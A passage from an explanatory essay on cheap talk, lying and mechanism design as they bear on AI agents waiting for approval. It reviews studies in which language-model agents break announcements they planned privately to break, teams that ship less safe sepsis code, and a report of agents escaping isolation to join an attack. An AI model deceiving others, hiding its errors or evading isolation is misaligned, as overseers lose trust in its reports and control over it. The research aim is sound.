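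Two agents may slant their reports in conflicting directions. If both agents in the advertising game waited, agent 1 would have a reason to praise campaign 1 and disparage campaign 2, and agent 2 would have a reason to do the opposite. The manager would hear two biased accounts just when both agents had left the decision to her.

### Lies, omissions and mistakes

Agents can mislead in several ways. If agent 1 promises to wait while planning to launch, it lies about its intentions. If it reports a bad result from a test of campaign 2 that never took place, it lies about its information. It could also run five tests and report only the worst two results, so that every statement is true but the overall impression is false. An agent that reports a faulty test it believes is making an error, not misrepresenting, because it isn't trying to make anyone believe something it doesn't believe itself.

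Theories differ in which of these they allow. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the literature into models such as Che and Kartik's, where speakers can withhold information but not lie, and models of cheap talk, where they can say anything. Srivastava and colleagues instead call a message an outright lie if it excludes the truth and a lie of omission if it includes the truth along with other possibilities. By this standard, the agent that says "high" when the right share is 0.5 tells a lie of omission, even though the manager knows exactly how vague the message is and is not deceived.

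Lies and errors call for different remedies. Averaging many reports tends to cancel out independent errors, but not slants in the same direction. Penalizing every false statement might also discourage honest agents from reporting uncertain findings.

Srivastava and colleagues add an uninformed speaker that talks as if it were informed. In the budget example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the speaker is uninformed and always says "low". By their formula, the split between the two messages moves from 0.30 to about 0.37. "Low" is now weaker evidence of a low value, so an informed agent is willing to say it more often, and the more even split makes its messages more informative. If the uninformed speaker always says "high" instead, the informed agent and the listener are both worse off. Uninformed speakers can therefore occasionally improve informed speakers' messages, but only if what they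 say runs opposite to the informed speakers' bias.

### What happens when the listener expects lies

A listener that knows exactly how a speaker distorts the truth can undo the distortion. Srivastava and colleagues report Sobel's finding that "fully anticipated lies don't interfere with the exchange of information". If an agent always adds 0.1 to its estimates out of habit, a manager who knows this can subtract 0.1 to recover the original estimate. But a strategic agent will change its reports once it expects the correction. A fixed bias that comes from training may therefore do less harm than a smaller one that adapts to the listener.

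In the advertising game, agent 1 wants agent 2 to think badly of campaign 2 whatever the tests found. If agent 1 always sends a warning, the warning carries no information, so agent 2 keeps its estimate of 0.48 and launches. This is the same equilibrium the agents would have reached without communicating.

The same happens if agent 1 has a real warning to give. Suppose a genuine warning would lower agent 2's estimate to 0, with the variance still at 1, while an unfounded one should leave it at 0.48. If agent 2 can't tell the two apart, it waits only if about three-quarters or more of such warnings are genuine. Otherwise it ignores all of them, including the genuine ones. An agent that has never lied then loses its influence because other agents in its position would lie.

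Speakers who will need the listener's trust again have a reason to hold back self-serving advice. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) ran an experiment with people in which a leader knew the likely return on a joint investment and could advise others to invest. Investing was often better for the leader than for the followers. Leaders protected their credibility by sometimes not recommending investments that would probably have been profitable for themselves. Agents that meet only once, or that can return under a new name, would not have this reason for restraint.

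## How language-model agents use and break announcements

Researchers have begun to run coordination games like those above with language models, the text-generating systems inside most current AI agents. None of these games contains an off switch or an overseer whose approval an agent can wait for, so they bear on corrigibility only by analogy. In a stag hunt, for example, hunting stag corresponds to waiting. Agrawal and colleagues' agents share one payoff, but most of the prompts in these games tell each model to maximise its own score, so a model that lies may just be following its instructions.

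### One word before a stag hunt

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a stag hunt for three rounds. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. If any model hunted hare, the stag hunters earned nothing and the hare hunters earned 3 each. In some games, every player first broadcast a single, non-binding word.

In groups of four different models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3), cooperation rose from 0% without the broadcast to 96.7% with it. In groups of two pairs, each from one model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. In cooperative rounds, 73% of messages were "stag". Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well.

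A model should hunt stag in this game if it assigns a probability above 30% to all three other players doing the same. If their choices are independent, that requires a probability of about 67% for each. One clear word from every player could plausibly raise its estimates that high.

However, this stag hunt lacks the temptation to mislead that underlies Aumann's objection. A hare hunter earns 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by luring them into hunting stag. People also coordinated well with two-way talk when they had nothing to gain by lying, so the models' success is roughly as expected. That success is weaker evidence about the cyber crisis game, where a side that plans to act wants the other to wait.

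Besides giving the models a channel, the broadcast prompt told them to send a message that would help them coordinate. The silent prompt had no such instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instruction rather than the channel, though probably not all of it.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tried a public goods game, in which four players decide how much to pay into a pot. The experimenters multiply the pot and divide it equally, and players can then pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128. Higher contributions always increase the group's total before punishment, so the loss must have come from punishment. With a multiplier of 4, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100%, but players lost nothing by keeping a promise to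 contribute, because each token came back to them in full.

### One player that always breaks its word

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used the same stag hunt but replaced one player with a short program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. They ran 20 games of five rounds in each condition, first with the same four models and later with groups that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the original group, all four players hunted stag in 77% of rounds without the program and in none with it.

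The fall to zero would have happened however the models behaved, because success requires all four players to hunt stag and the program never does. The models' behaviour shows only in the choices of the other three players, who hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth.

The same choices would have looked much less like a collapse under a different rule. If three stag hunters had been enough, the three models would have succeeded in about 94% of first rounds, assuming independent choices, and would have had less reason to stop hunting stag. In off-switch games, the damage from one defector likewise depends on how the agents' actions combine.

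A second version of the program broke its announcements only half the time, which gives a better measure of lost trust. If the models had remained as cooperative as before, the group should have succeeded in roughly 40% of rounds. It succeeded in 12%, so much of the shortfall came from the models' reaction.

Models responded very differently to the program that always cheated. In the original group, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in every game against it. Qwen and Llama usually kept hunting stag at least some of the time, and earned 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for the models that switched. El Mir and colleagues rightly see the persistent models as exploitable, but an overseer might welcome the same trait if it meant that an agent kept waiting after another agent had broken its promise.

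### Telling players that some messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues also limited who could see whose words, with no cheating program in the game. In a ring, each player saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, one central player saw everyone's words and the others saw only the central player's word. The table shows how often all four players hunted stag.

| Visible words | Players told about visibility | Players not told |
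|---|---|---|
| everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| neighbours' only (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| mostly the central player's (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation failed because the players reasoned about what they could not see, since the players who weren't told lost the same messages and mostly still cooperated. That may be right, but there is reason for caution because the two conditions differ by 30 percentage points even in the top row, where nothing was hidden.

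The prompts probably explain some of that gap. The version that described visibility also asked the models to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other version left out the number of players, and when it hid a player's messages, it also hid that player's past actions. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the limits on visibility from the effect of a hint to worry about them. The result would also be a poor reason to hide such limits from real agents, because an agent that doesn't know about an unseen player can't take precautions against that player.

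### When the simulator reverses the action

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied a stag hunt in which a group could succeed without unanimity. In their main setting, the group needed three of its five players to hunt stag. All five players in a game were copies of the same model, and Liu and colleagues repeated the games with seven models. The players chose in turn and could see the earlier players' public choices.

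The simulator secretly reversed some players' choices. If one of these players chose stag, the public record showed hare, with a new justification to match, and the game counted the choice as hare. Liu and colleagues calculated the success rate both with and without the reversals. When four of the five players had their choices reversed, 12% of rounds succeeded, compared with 78% if the original choices had counted.

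Most of this difference is arithmetic. If all five players choose stag and the simulator changes four of those choices to hare, only one stag hunter remains, but the hunt needs three. It can succeed only if at least two of the four reversed players originally chose hare, so the group is more likely to fail when the models are more cooperative. With only one player reversed, a unanimous group still has four stag hunters, and both success rates were 97%.

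The models reacted to some extent, since players whose choices the simulator left alone hunted stag less often as reversals became more common. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to choose stag for every 10-point increase in the share of stag choices already on the record. The prompt, which asked the players to help the group coordinate, may also have contributed to the 78%.

The simulator changed the action along with the report, so the public record always matched what happened and the experiment did not test lying. The situation is closer to one in which an agent decides to wait for approval but a software fault launches its campaign anyway. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of misleading messages would require falsifying the report while leaving the action unchanged.

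### Announcements that the models did not write

Two studies by largely the same researchers measure how often models depart from what they have announced. The first, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave nine models an announcement that they had supposedly made, told them the other players' announcements, and asked for their actual choice. It covered every distinct combination of announcements in six one-round games with three to five players, and took the most common of five answers. On average, the models departed from the assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

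This figure depends on which announcements were assigned, so it does not measure how dishonest a model is. In the diner's dilemma, one of the games, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. Half of the assigned announcements were for the cheap dish, so a model that ignored the announcements and always ordered the expensive dish would "break its promise" half the time. In the public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing. Five out of six assigned announcements were for some positive amount, so a model that always contributed nothing would score 83%. GPT-5's scores matched these, at 50% in the diner's dilemma and 83% in the public goods game.

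The models took some account of the group's welfare. When they could gain by departing from the announcement, they did so in 73% of cases where this would not make the group worse off and in 38% of cases where it would. The two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so the gap may partly reflect which games were easier to work out.

Shi and colleagues also had another model read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the explanations usually showed little or no awareness of the breach. The models may have broken the promises without noticing, or they may have noticed but not mentioned it, since the prompt asked only for brief reasoning and someone else had written the promises.

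### Announcements that the models wrote themselves

The second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removes that problem. It placed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds and repeated each condition 20 times. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose an action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

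The next table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in single-model groups. The figure in brackets is the share of those breaches in which the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma: the group splits the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Crowded bar: going pays only if fewer than half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
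| Shared lake: fishing collapses if the total catch is too high | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer: one player must give up a reward or all the others lose | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods: contributions benefit everyone | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link: the reward depends on the lowest effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

On average across the table, agents broke about half of their announcements, and they had already planned about four-fifths of those breaches. No model was consistently honest or consistently dishonest. A developer who had tested Llama only in the shared-lake scenario would have badly misjudged how it would behave in the crowded-bar scenario.

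Each agent had to settle on a plan before announcing anything, and this order probably matters, as it did in Charness's experiment. The prompt also had separate questions about what the agent planned to do and what it would say, which might suggest that the two could differ. And a written plan is only text that the model produced, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it may not reveal what led to the choice.

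Breaking an announcement can even help the group. In the diner's dilemma, GPT and Llama agents both broke almost all of their announcements. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama agents did the reverse and earned 2.99.

Honesty did not guarantee cooperation either. In the first round of the diner's dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement. In the second round only 6% did, but the agents still ordered the expensive dish and now announced that they would. GPT agents in the public goods game went from breaking 97% of their announcements to breaking 5%, but by then they were contributing almost nothing. Agents in an off-switch game could likewise become honest by announcing that they will act without approval and then doing so.

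The weakest-link game is the closest of the six to the cyber crisis game, because everyone gains if all choose high effort, but a player who does so alone loses. Claude agents kept every announcement and earned 5, the highest possible payoff for the group. GPT agents broke 57% of their announcements in the first round. In the last round they broke only 11%, but earned just 0.64 each. They had become mostly truthful without reaching a good equilibrium, as people did in Clark and colleagues' game with self-signalling announcements.

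### When models read announcements differently

Agents built on different models may disagree about what an announcement means. Shi and colleagues put one Llama agent among four GPT agents in the diner's dilemma. The Llama agent earned 0.82 a round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. Letting it announce last, after seeing all the others' announcements, made its position worse.

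Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so these gaps depend only on who orders the expensive dish. The gap of 2.60 in the group with Claude means the Llama agent ordered it 52 percentage points less often than the others. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the announcement of a cheap dish as a commitment and ordered accordingly, while GPT and Claude treated it as cheap talk. Groups that mixed only GPT and Claude had no such gap. Both models ordered the expensive dish from the start, and by the fourth round both announced it truthfully.

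A fixed tendency to trust announcements can't explain all of the results. When Shi and colleagues put two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 2.85 more than the others. With three Claude agents instead, the two Llama agents were again far behind. This reversal deserves a follow-up, and it supports Shi and colleagues' advice to test the particular combination of models before deploying it.

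The same mismatch would be dangerous in the cyber crisis game, where the two systems would probably come from different developers. If one side took "I will wait" as a commitment and the other did not, the first side could wait while the other acted.

### Teams that share a goal

Agents can also fail together when none of them has a reason to lie. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, using five Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. In each team, one agent managed the project and eight wrote code. The study included about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

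The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases. The shortfall was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. Stronger models had larger shortfalls on this task, but on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall of the five, at 3 points.

More communication did not reliably help. A group chat helped the teams of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat on the sepsis task but did not work consistently. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried requiring separate reviewers, the other coders or the manager to approve each piece of work. None of these reviews reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems.

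Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any file, worked better. A shared safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, helped only modestly by itself. Using both was most reliable. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's team back to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, it brought every team within a few points of a single agent except Opus 4.6's, which remained 8 points behind.

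The likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team after adjusting for differences between models. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues also adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker on the news task. The same adjustment hardly changed the specification's benefit, so the specification probably worked by making the coders more cautious.

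One of the less successful arrangements, and the one closest to corrigibility, required any coder with a safety concern to report it to the manager, who would decide what to do. It didn't reliably close the gap on the sepsis task, perhaps because an agent that never tests the whole program has nothing to report. A rule that agents must ask before doing something risky has the same weakness if no agent is responsible for finding out what is risky.

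Communication can also help agents coordinate harmful conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

### An experiment that would test the question directly

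A direct test needs agents that can actually wait for approval, payoffs for which theory makes a clear prediction, and messages that researchers can compare with the facts. The following design is a proposal, not a published study.

Two agents in a closed test environment each control one advertising campaign, with tools to launch it, submit it for approval or cancel it. A program plays the manager and makes errors at a known rate. The program sometimes refuses a submitted campaign, and the researchers record whether the agent obeys. Without this step, the researchers would learn only that an agent picks an option called "wait".

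The agents play the advertising game with three different charges for launching without approval, and they play two versions of the cyber crisis game. The modified version lowers the payoff for acting while the other side waits from 4 to 2.5, which removes the reason to lie. It also lowers the payoff for waiting while the other side acts from 2 to 1.25, so that a listener still needs a confidence of one third before waiting. Without the second change, the researchers could not tell whether behaviour changed because messages had become more credible or because waiting had become less risky.

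| Game | Predicted without messages | Predicted effect of "I will wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, no charge | both act | none |
| Advertising, charge of 0.05 | both act or both wait | more waiting if the agents trust each other |
| Advertising, charge of 0.10 | both wait | none |
| Cyber crisis, original | both act or both wait | more waiting if the agents trust each other |
| Cyber crisis, modified | both act or both wait | more waiting, with no incentive to lie |

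Some payoff differences are as small as 0.02, and a model might overlook them. Before each game, the researchers should therefore ask each agent for its best reply to every choice the other agent could make, and separately analyse the agents that answer wrongly.

Each game needs a condition with no messages, one with one-way announcements, one with two-way announcements, and one in which the agents exchange irrelevant messages. The rest of the prompt must stay the same across conditions, to avoid the problems in the stag hunt studies. In half of the runs with announcements, the agents write down a plan before they announce, and in the other half they announce first. Half of all runs should also give the three tools neutral names, since a model may have learned in training to favour anything labelled "approval" regardless of the payoffs.

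The main measure is how often both agents wait. The researchers should also record how often agents that promise to wait actually do, and ask each listener, before and after the message, how likely the other agent is to wait. If a message raises that estimate above the required confidence and the listener still acts, a lack of trust doesn't explain why it acted.

A second part would test how accurately agents report evidence. The researchers would give each agent private test results and keep the originals, so they could measure any exaggeration exactly. If two agents considering the same action share their independent estimates honestly, both should act when the estimates are 0.48 each, and both should wait when they are 0.6 and −0.6. In the advertising game, the researchers could tell some pairs that the other agent's opinion rests on a separate test, and others that it comes from a known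 bias. If the theory is right, agents in the second group have more reason to misreport what they know about the other's campaign.

About 170 pairs per condition would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if joint waiting rose from 50% to 65%. The wording and the story should vary across pairs, because a model may give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Some pairs should combine models from different developers.

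The advertising game without a charge would be especially informative because theory predicts that talk will achieve nothing there. If agents that understand the payoffs still promise to wait and keep their word, something other than the stated payoffs must be the reason, most likely their training. Researchers could then gradually raise the gain from breaking the promise to find out how large it must be before the agents break it.

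## Mediators and rewards for truthful reports

In the games so far, the agents communicated under fixed rules. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose the rules. The designer starts with the behaviour they want and looks for messages, recommendations and payments that make it an equilibrium. For instance, to get two agents to wait, the designer could add a mediator, a trusted party or program that collects the agents' reports and recommends a choice to each. If recommendations are not enough, the designer can charge agents for acting without approval or pay them for accurate reports.

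### Recommendations that agents want to follow

Aumann showed in 1974 that a mediator can help players even if it knows nothing they don't know. Forges and Ray (2024) retell one of his examples in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. These are its main payoffs, with Ann choosing the row and Ben the column:

| Ann ↓ / Ben → | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

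The mediator picks one of the three cells other than the bottom right, each with probability 1/3. It privately tells Ann her row and Ben his column. If Ann hears "top", Ben is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right", so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from playing "bottom". If she hears "bottom", she knows Ben heard "left", and obeying gives her 7 instead of 6. The same holds for Ben, so both obey and get 5 on average. Aumann's full game has a third move for each player, which the mediator never recommends. Without a mediator, the best equilibrium for both players gives each about 4.67.

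A correlated equilibrium is a probability p for each combination of choices such that no player gains by disobeying. For every choice a that the mediator might recommend to a player, and every alternative b, the obedience constraint is

Σ p(a, others' choices) × [payoff from a − payoff from b] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might have been told to do.

In the cyber crisis game, let x be the probability that the mediator tells both sides to wait, and y the probability that it tells nation A's system to wait and nation B's to act. A's system obeys an instruction to wait if 6x + 2y ≥ 4x + 3y, which simplifies to y ≤ 2x. This means it must be at least one-third confident that B's system was also told to wait, the same threshold as before. A mediator that always tells both sides to wait meets this condition, since each side gets 6 by obeying and 4 by acting.

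Such a mediator avoids part of Aumann's objection to cheap talk because, unlike a side that plans to act, it has no reason to lure anyone into waiting. But it can't make either side obey. If each expects the other to ignore the recommendation and act, both will act. People in experiments do take account of whether advice is worth following. Forges and Ray report that in one study, using a game much like Ann and Ben's, players followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not. Still, the second figure means that people often followed advice that was not in their interest.

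A mediator can also settle disputes about which equilibrium to play. When the advertising model has two equilibria, each with one agent waiting and the other switched off, the mediator could choose between them with a public coin toss. Neither agent would gain by defying the result.

### Honesty and obedience

Myerson (1982, 1986) and Forges (1986) extended the idea to agents that know different things. In a communication equilibrium, each agent privately reports its information to the mediator, which then recommends a choice to each. No agent can gain by lying, disobeying the recommendation, or both, if the others are honest and obedient.

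Suppose agent 1 has information s and agent 2 has information t. The mediator's plan gives a probability π(a₁, a₂ | s, t) to each pair of recommendations. For every false report r that agent 1 could make, and every rule d for replacing a recommended choice with another, the plan must satisfy

E[u₁(a₁, a₂) | report s, then obey] ≥ E[u₁(d(a₁), a₂) | report r, then follow d].

Knowing s, agent 1 averages each side over t and over the recommendations, which the mediator draws from π(· | s, t) on the left and from π(· | r, t) on the right. The same constraint applies to agent 2.

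The constraint covers agents that lie and then disobey the mediator. In the advertising game, suppose the mediator tells both agents to wait whenever agent 1 reports a bad test of campaign 2. Agent 1 could raise its expected payoff from −0.10 to 0.39 by inventing such a test, and to 0.41 by then launching its own campaign despite the instruction to wait.

Myerson (2007) gives a numerical example of an honesty constraint in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. An object is worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each trader's two possible values are equally likely, and only that trader knows which is true. If the mediator always proposes a price halfway between the reported values, a seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming $80.

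Myerson's solution is to make trade less certain when only one trader reports being eager, meaning a value of $0 for the seller or $100 for the buyer. They then trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager trader a profit of $20. An eager seller now expects $33.33 from either report, so honesty is an equilibrium. The drawback is that one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides does not happen.

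This plan depends on keeping the reports confidential. A seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would expect about $67 from claiming $80 but only $50 from reporting honestly. A mediator for AI agents would likewise have to hide each agent's report from the other until both had reported.

In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Dai and Merotto (2026) study a class of games that includes firms setting prices, where each firm wants to charge more when its rivals do. If the firms' private information is about their costs, no mediator can get useful reports from them. Every firm would like its rivals to charge more, but a low-cost firm gains most because it earns more on each extra sale. To get honest reports, a mediator would have to reward reports of low costs with higher prices from rivals, but the firms would not choose prices that fit such a plan.

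If the private information concerns demand instead, a mediator can sometimes get firms to report honestly by rewarding them with information. A firm that reports low demand faces lower prices from its rivals on average, but it learns more about what they will do. This works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Dai and Merotto also find cases in which a mediator can get honest reports even though public announcements would convey nothing.

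Their results concern prices, which can take any value, so they do not carry over directly to agents choosing between acting, waiting and switching off. They do show that a mediator that cannot make payments has little to offer in return for truthful reports. The mediator also serves the firms, since each does at least as well with it as without it. This is why regulators worry about pricing software that collects rivals' data. A mediator that helps AI agents coordinate could likewise help them act without approval, if they prefer to.

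### What the revelation principle promises

Under the revelation principle, in a wide range of cases, any outcome that agents can reach in an equilibrium of any communication procedure is also the outcome of a plan in which they report honestly to a mediator and obey it. In these cases, a more complex procedure, such as several rounds of negotiation or a vote, cannot succeed where a simple mediator fails.

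In Myerson's proof, the mediator does the agents' lying for them. Given any procedure and an equilibrium in which the agents lie and disobey, a mediator could ask the agents for the truth, work out the lies each would have told, run the procedure on those lies, and recommend what each agent would then have done. An agent that gained by deceiving this mediator would also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

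The principle is useful even if nobody builds the mediator. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists find the best such plan and then translate it into a more realistic institution. For corrigibility, the principle is most useful for proving that something can't be done. If no honest and obedient plan has all the agents waiting, no other form of communication will get them all to wait, as long as the payoffs stay the same.

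The principle does not guarantee that the honest equilibrium is the only one. The agents may still reach another, such as the one in which they ignore the mediator. The principle also assumes that the mediator keeps its promises. Doval and Skreta (2018) point out that economists often assume this for technical convenience. An agent that expects the mediator to use its report against it later has a reason to withhold information.

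*The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that the revelation principle can fail in interactions with several stages if the agents' behaviour must remain rational even after somebody makes a mistake. In the paper's example, the mediator needs an extra message, a "free pass", which promises a player that the mediator will almost certainly ignore the player's later reports. Without the pass, a player who has made a mistake would hide it to avoid punishment. An AI agent that has launched something in error would have a similar reason to hide it if the mediator punished confessions.

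Agents can reach these equilibria by learning instead of working them out by reasoning. *Bayes correlated equilibria, no-regret dynamics in Bayesian games* (2023) describes learning rules that lead to a communication equilibrium. Agents following these rules adjust their behaviour until none would have done better in the past by misreporting, disobeying the mediator, or both. But they may still settle on a bad equilibrium.

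### Why no mediator can rescue the advertising game

In the advertising game, the agents know each other's beliefs, so they have nothing to report and the mediator can only recommend choices. No agent will follow a recommendation to make a strictly dominated choice, whatever it thinks the other has been told. Removing such choices step by step leaves acting as each agent's only option, as it did without a mediator. Both agents acting is therefore the only correlated equilibrium, and by the revelation principle, no exchange of messages can change this.

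Letting the agents commit to the mediator's plan in advance would not help in the advertising game either. If agent 2 committed to a plan in which both wait, agent 1 would decline and launch, because it would get 0.41 instead of 0.39. If agent 2's commitment lapsed whenever agent 1 declined, agent 1 would expect only −0.10 from declining, and the result would be different. Advance commitment does help in a different game described by Forges and Ray, where step-by-step elimination leaves one outcome, worth 3 to each player, but both would commit in advance to a random plan worth 4.

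A mediator can do more if the agents' opinions rest on private tests. It could pool the test results for the two campaigns, which makes waiting the best choice for both agents. It could also withhold each agent's findings from the other when sharing them would reduce deference, as with the two agents whose estimates of the same action agreed. If the mediator always recommends waiting and passes the reports only to the overseer, the agents learn nothing new, so both would still wait. But unless the reports make the overseer more reliable, the agents lose the higher payoff they would have gotten by comparing results.

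### Charging for action

If recommendations can't help, the firm has to change what the agents stand to gain. The earlier table covers charges of 0.05 and 0.10 on both agents. Unrounded payoffs give the exact limits. These limits and the other charge figures below are calculated from the formulas of Agrawal and colleagues and are not published results.

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects 0.4095 from acting and 0.3882 from waiting, a difference of 0.0213. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 expects −0.0960 from acting and −0.1818 from waiting, a difference of 0.0858. Agent 2 will wait without a charge if agent 1 waits, but if agent 1 acts, a charge of about 0.0705 is needed to make agent 2 wait.

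| Who pays the charge | Both waiting is an equilibrium above | Both waiting is the only equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 only | 0.0213 | 0.0858 |
| agent 2 only | never | never |
| both, the same amount | 0.0213 | 0.0705 |

The firm can therefore get both agents to wait by charging agent 1 alone. If the charge is above 0.0858, agent 1 does best by waiting whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 then chooses to wait without being charged. Charging only agent 2 fails because agent 1 would still launch.

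A smaller charge leaves both equilibria in place, so it works only if agent 1 trusts agent 2 to wait. Agent 1 must be about 87% sure of this with a charge of 0.03, 56% sure with 0.05, and 24% sure with 0.07. A trusted mediator could give agent 1 that confidence, so a mediator and a small charge together can have the same effect as a large charge.

In the cyber crisis game, no single firm sets the charges for both sides. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) analyses situations of this kind, in which several principals each design rules for their own agents. But one nation could solve the problem alone. With Agrawal and colleagues' payoffs, a charge above 1 on nation A's system would make that system always wait. B's system would then do best to wait too, provided it believed that the charge existed.

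### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

A designer can also pay for the reports themselves. Groves payments, named after the economist Theodore Groves, make an agent bear the effect of its report on everyone else. The forum post *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014) gives the example of Jack and Jill, who are deciding whether to have a room painted for $300. Each reports what the painting is worth to them, and they go ahead if the reports add up to at least $300. Each then pays $300 minus the other's report.

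Jack's report affects whether the room is painted but not what he pays if it is. Suppose the painting is worth $120 to him and Jill reports $160. If he exaggerates enough to get the room painted, he pays $140 for something worth $120 to him. If Jill's report is high enough that he would pay less than $120, understating the value may lose him the painting. Honesty is therefore his best choice whatever Jill reports. But the payments don't cover the bill. If Jack reports $120 and Jill reports $200, they pay $280 between them, and someone else has to pay the remaining $20.

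A related payment would fix the biased budget reports in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the agent wants a share 0.1 higher than the right share θ. Suppose the manager charges the agent 0.2 times whatever share y it receives. The agent's total loss is then (y − θ − 0.1)² + 0.2y, which is lowest at y = θ, so the agent has no reason to exaggerate. But the manager has to know the bias. If the bias is 0.15, the same charge leaves a bias of 0.05, and the agent's reports can distinguish at most three levels of budget.

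In the advertising game, the agents already share one payoff, so making agent 1 care about agent 2's results would not change its incentives. Agent 1 has a reason to misreport because it thinks agent 2 is mistaken, so a reward for accuracy suits this case better.

### Scoring reports against the facts

If the outcome eventually becomes known, the designer can use a scoring rule, which rewards an agent according to how well its forecast matched it. A simple version gives a score of 1 minus the squared error. Suppose agent 1 believes that a campaign has a 68% chance of being profitable. It expects a score of 0.78 if it reports 68% and 0.73 if it reports 90%. The expected loss from misreporting is the square of the difference between the agent's report and its belief.

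Rules that look just as sensible can encourage exaggeration. If the firm paid the agent the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome, the agent would expect 0.56 from honestly saying 68% and 0.68 from saying 100%.

An agent also weighs its score against its other interests. Suppose the manager in the budget example grants whatever share the agent reports. If the manager penalises errors k times as heavily as the agent minds missing its preferred share, the agent exaggerates by 0.1/(1 + k), which is still 0.01 when k = 9.

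For corrigibility, a harder problem is that the overseer doesn't see the outcomes of actions it refuses. If agent 1 falsely says that campaign 2 would do badly and the manager cancels it, nobody finds out what the campaign would have earned, and agent 1 isn't penalized for the lie. The manager could run small trials of one in ten rejected campaigns, chosen at random, and multiply the agent's score on those by ten to make up for the untested ones. That would restore the incentive to be truthful, but it would require taking some actions that the overseer has rejected, which is unacceptable if those actions are dangerous.

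### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards agents for reports that help predict what other agents will report, so the designer never needs to learn the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the method in 2005. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is a variant that asks people for their own answers and for predictions of how others will answer.

Here is a small example, calculated for illustration. A campaign is equally likely to be good or bad, and two agents each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. If agent 1's test says "good", agent 2's test will say "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Before anyone reported, the chance was 0.5. The designer pays agent 1 the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of agent 2's report after and before hearing from agent 1:

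- If the reports agree, agent 1 gets ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31.
- If they differ, it gets ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45.

If agent 2 is honest, agent 1's expected reward is about 0.07 for telling the truth and −0.21 for reporting the opposite. Agent 1 does better when its report agrees with agent 2's, and its own test result is its best guide to what agent 2 will report.

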